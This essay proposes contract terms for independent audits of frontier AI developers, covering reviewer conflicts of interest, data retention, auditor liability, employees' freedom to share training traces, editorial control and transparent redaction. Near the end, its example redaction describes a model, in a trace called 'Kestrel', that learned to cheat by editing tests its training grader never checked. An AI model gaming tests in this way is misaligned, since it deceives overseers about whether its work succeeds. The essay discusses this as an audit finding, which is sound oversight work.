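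In an earlier essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many of the Forum's members have ties to the industry through donors and former employers. Such ties give an evaluator a motive to be lenient, but they don't show that any finding was wrong. Banning every evaluator who has them would exclude many of the people who know how these models work.

The contract could instead require each reviewer to disclose jobs, consulting, shares and job offers from the past two years. The developer could promise not to recruit any of them until six months after publication. The organisation should disclose its own interests too. According to thezvi, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which readers of Goodfire's findings would want to know.

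Reuters reported that the companies discussed stopping evaluators embedded at one developer from working at a rival at the same time. Such a rule, if applied to whole organisations, would have prevented METR from working with both Anthropic and OpenAI that autumn. It would also make companies hard to compare.

A rule for individuals is more practical. METR (2026) says it already separates its teams. Only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its output, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename. The contract could require similar separation, and a gap of several months before anyone who has read training traces starts auditing a rival developer. To compare results, one person could read both teams' finished findings without seeing the underlying traces.

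### Escorts, copies and liability

An escort can stop reviewers from copying files, but the developer also learns what the reviewers are looking for. That is tolerable for a week's visit but less so over several months, when an escort would also be expensive. The developer could instead log every file the reviewers open, have its security team check the log without sharing it with the team under audit, and let the reviewers interview staff without an escort. METR proposed private staff interviews the day before Anthropic announced its agreement.

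Retention causes a similar disagreement. The developer wants the auditor to delete everything immediately, but the auditor needs its evidence if someone disputes the report. If the contract guarantees the auditor access to the developer's unchanged copy for a set period, such as two years, the auditor can delete everything except its notes and the approved excerpts. The deletion clause should also cover anything derived from the traces, such as AI-written summaries, because a clause that mentions only "transcripts" would let the auditor keep them.

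Liability is harder, because the auditor may not be able to pay. In March 2026, attackers stole a key to METR's account for public models after a researcher left a server exposed. They used $600,000 worth of credits over several weeks, according to ITPro's *Hackers ran up a $600,000 AI bill after swiping API keys*. The developer had given METR the credits for free. METR reported that in May, attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through another exposed part of its systems.

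If attackers had stolen the traces of an unreleased model instead, the loss could have exceeded what a non-profit could repay. Unlimited liability would therefore compensate the developer poorly, but it would give the developer a powerful threat against an auditor deciding whether to publish unwelcome findings.

The contract could cap the auditor's liability at a sum the auditor can insure, except for deliberate leaks. In exchange, the auditor would follow a written list of security measures and report any breach within a day. Publishing through the agreed redaction procedure should never count as a leak under the contract.

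### When employees don't know what they may share

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, according to thezvi, had been closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers deny leaking secrets and call the stated reasons a pretext. To decide between these accounts, an outsider would need to see what the researchers shared and the rules they were working under.

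The dismissals could deter other employees from sharing traces, whichever account is true. Suppose an engineer is preparing traces for an auditor and finds one that contradicts a safety claim. She thinks she is allowed to share it but isn't certain. She could lose her job if she shares it and is wrong, whereas probably nobody will notice if she leaves it out. Even a small chance of dismissal therefore makes leaving it out safer for her, and a well-publicised dismissal makes that chance seem larger. If her colleagues broke a clear rule, publishing it would reassure her. But if nobody can say exactly what was forbidden, she will withhold even traces that she may be allowed to share.

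One of the three, Mikita Balesni, says he saw outside auditors negotiating with OpenAI over small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why, given Altman's public promise, and "nobody had a good answer". All three regard the November terms as a retreat from that promise. They have inside knowledge of the company but also a grievance against it.

OpenAI's rule on interviews may add to the deterrent. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against publishing rumours and employees' mistakes. Apollo can also report when OpenAI declines to confirm something. But asking for confirmation may reveal which employee talked.

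Anthropic's rule for METR is easier for an employee to follow because it names three excluded categories and allows the rest. A researcher explaining why a model writes so little reasoning might still reveal details of its architecture. The contract should give staff a written list of what they can share without asking, a named person who answers questions about doubtful cases within a day, and protection from punishment for honest mistakes. The auditor should have a confidential way to receive complaints that don't include trace text, so employees can at least report that something is missing.

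### Who should control the report

AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the evaluators, calls for them to have full editorial control, no other significant business with frontier AI companies and no payment that depends on their findings. It also calls for several organisations at each company, free to say where they disagree, and for openness about methods and access, and protection from retaliation. More than 100 people had signed the letter when it appeared on September 18. The number later passed 200, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.

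The signatories have an interest in the outcome, since some of them would do the work. The Forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is head of governance at Transluce, which OpenAI later chose as an assessor. Their argument doesn't depend on their motives, though. A developer that selects the auditor, sets the scope and edits the report can hide a bad result without lying. It can also do this without using any of its formal powers. Evaluators know that their privileged access "comes at a cost", Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters. Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 cannot stop a developer from using the prospect of future access to influence current work. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, concludes that a truly independent investigation wouldn't give OpenAI the final say over so much of what is investigated.

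Developers can reply that an auditor doesn't always know which sentence is dangerous to publish. A remark about a grader may look harmless to someone who has never designed one. Describing a weak safeguard too early could help attackers, and a trade secret can't be withdrawn once it is public. Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, asks for outside assessments that are "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose", which implies limits suited to the task. OpenAI says there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations. Because these audits are voluntary, developers may refuse them altogether if the terms frighten them.

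These reasons justify letting a developer read a draft and remove particular details, but not letting it approve the conclusions. Anthropic has shown that a leading developer can give up its veto, but it did so for METR, an auditor it already knew, and nobody has yet seen how it reacts when METR publishes something damaging. For a new auditor, a temporary right to approve the wording of quotations would protect the developer's secrets without giving it control over the findings.

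It is harder to write a contract that stops a developer from using future access to influence an auditor. A fixed term of, say, two years that the developer can't cancel over findings would help, as would having an outside body choose the next auditor. Short pilots such as Transluce's six-week one make the problem worse, because an auditor hoping to be invited back writes its report just as the developer is deciding whether to do so.

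### Redactions that a reader can judge

A reader can't judge a redaction without knowing whether the auditor saw the missing material. The auditor may have read it, the developer may have refused to share it, or the auditor may never have known it existed. A right to disclose "redactions" covers only the first case, so contracts should also let the auditor list the requests the developer refused and describe any known gaps in the data.

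The contract must explicitly permit the auditor to disclose that it was refused access, because a careful auditor will otherwise say nothing about a refusal. METR warns its own staff that confirming they lack access to something can reveal confidential information "by exclusion".

Earlier reports offer some precedents for disclosing redactions. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 discusses five redactions, each with a footnote giving the reason. METR (2026) generally agreed with the four labelled "intellectual property protection" but noted that one passage was only commercially sensitive. It would have added operational security to the fifth label, "public safety reasons". For METR's GPT-5 evaluation, Sato, of METR, listed the removed material, including some longer extracts from reasoning traces, and said the removals did not affect the conclusions. In the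 monitoring pilot, by contrast, the evaluators couldn't disclose redactions on their own.

These precedents suggest the following rules.

1. The contract lists the permitted reasons for a redaction, such as personal data, credentials, hazardous detail, unfixed security flaws and specified trade secrets. Embarrassment isn't one of them.
2. The developer has a fixed time to respond, perhaps ten working days. After that, the auditor may publish.
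3. Each removal stays visible in the text, with its length, its reason and a description written by the auditor.
4. The auditor says whether it read the original, whether it agrees with the reason and which findings depend on the passage.
5. If the two sides disagree, an independent person with permission to read the original decides within a week.
6. Each redaction has a review date, such as the model's release or the repair of a flaw, when the developer restores the text or explains why it can't.
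7. Every report opens with a statement on redactions, even if there were none.

The last rule matters because readers will notice a missing redaction statement if every report has to include one. The Hugging Face report opens with such a statement, in which METR writes that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". If auditors include one only when the developer permits it, its absence could mean either that nothing was removed or that the auditor isn't allowed to say.

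In the Kestrel trace, the developer's agent explained that the training grader never checked for edited tests. An auditor could publish the passage like this:

> [The developer asked us to remove 17 words on how it scores this training task because they contain a trade secret. We read the original and agree that they do. Our second finding, that training rewarded the cheating, depends on the removed words. The removal will be reviewed when the model is released.] …so the model has learned to edit them.

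This note gives a rival very little information, but it shows readers that the second finding rests on evidence the auditor has seen and the public hasn't. They can then decide how far to trust the auditor on that point. The finding would look like a guess if there were only a black bar in place of the note.
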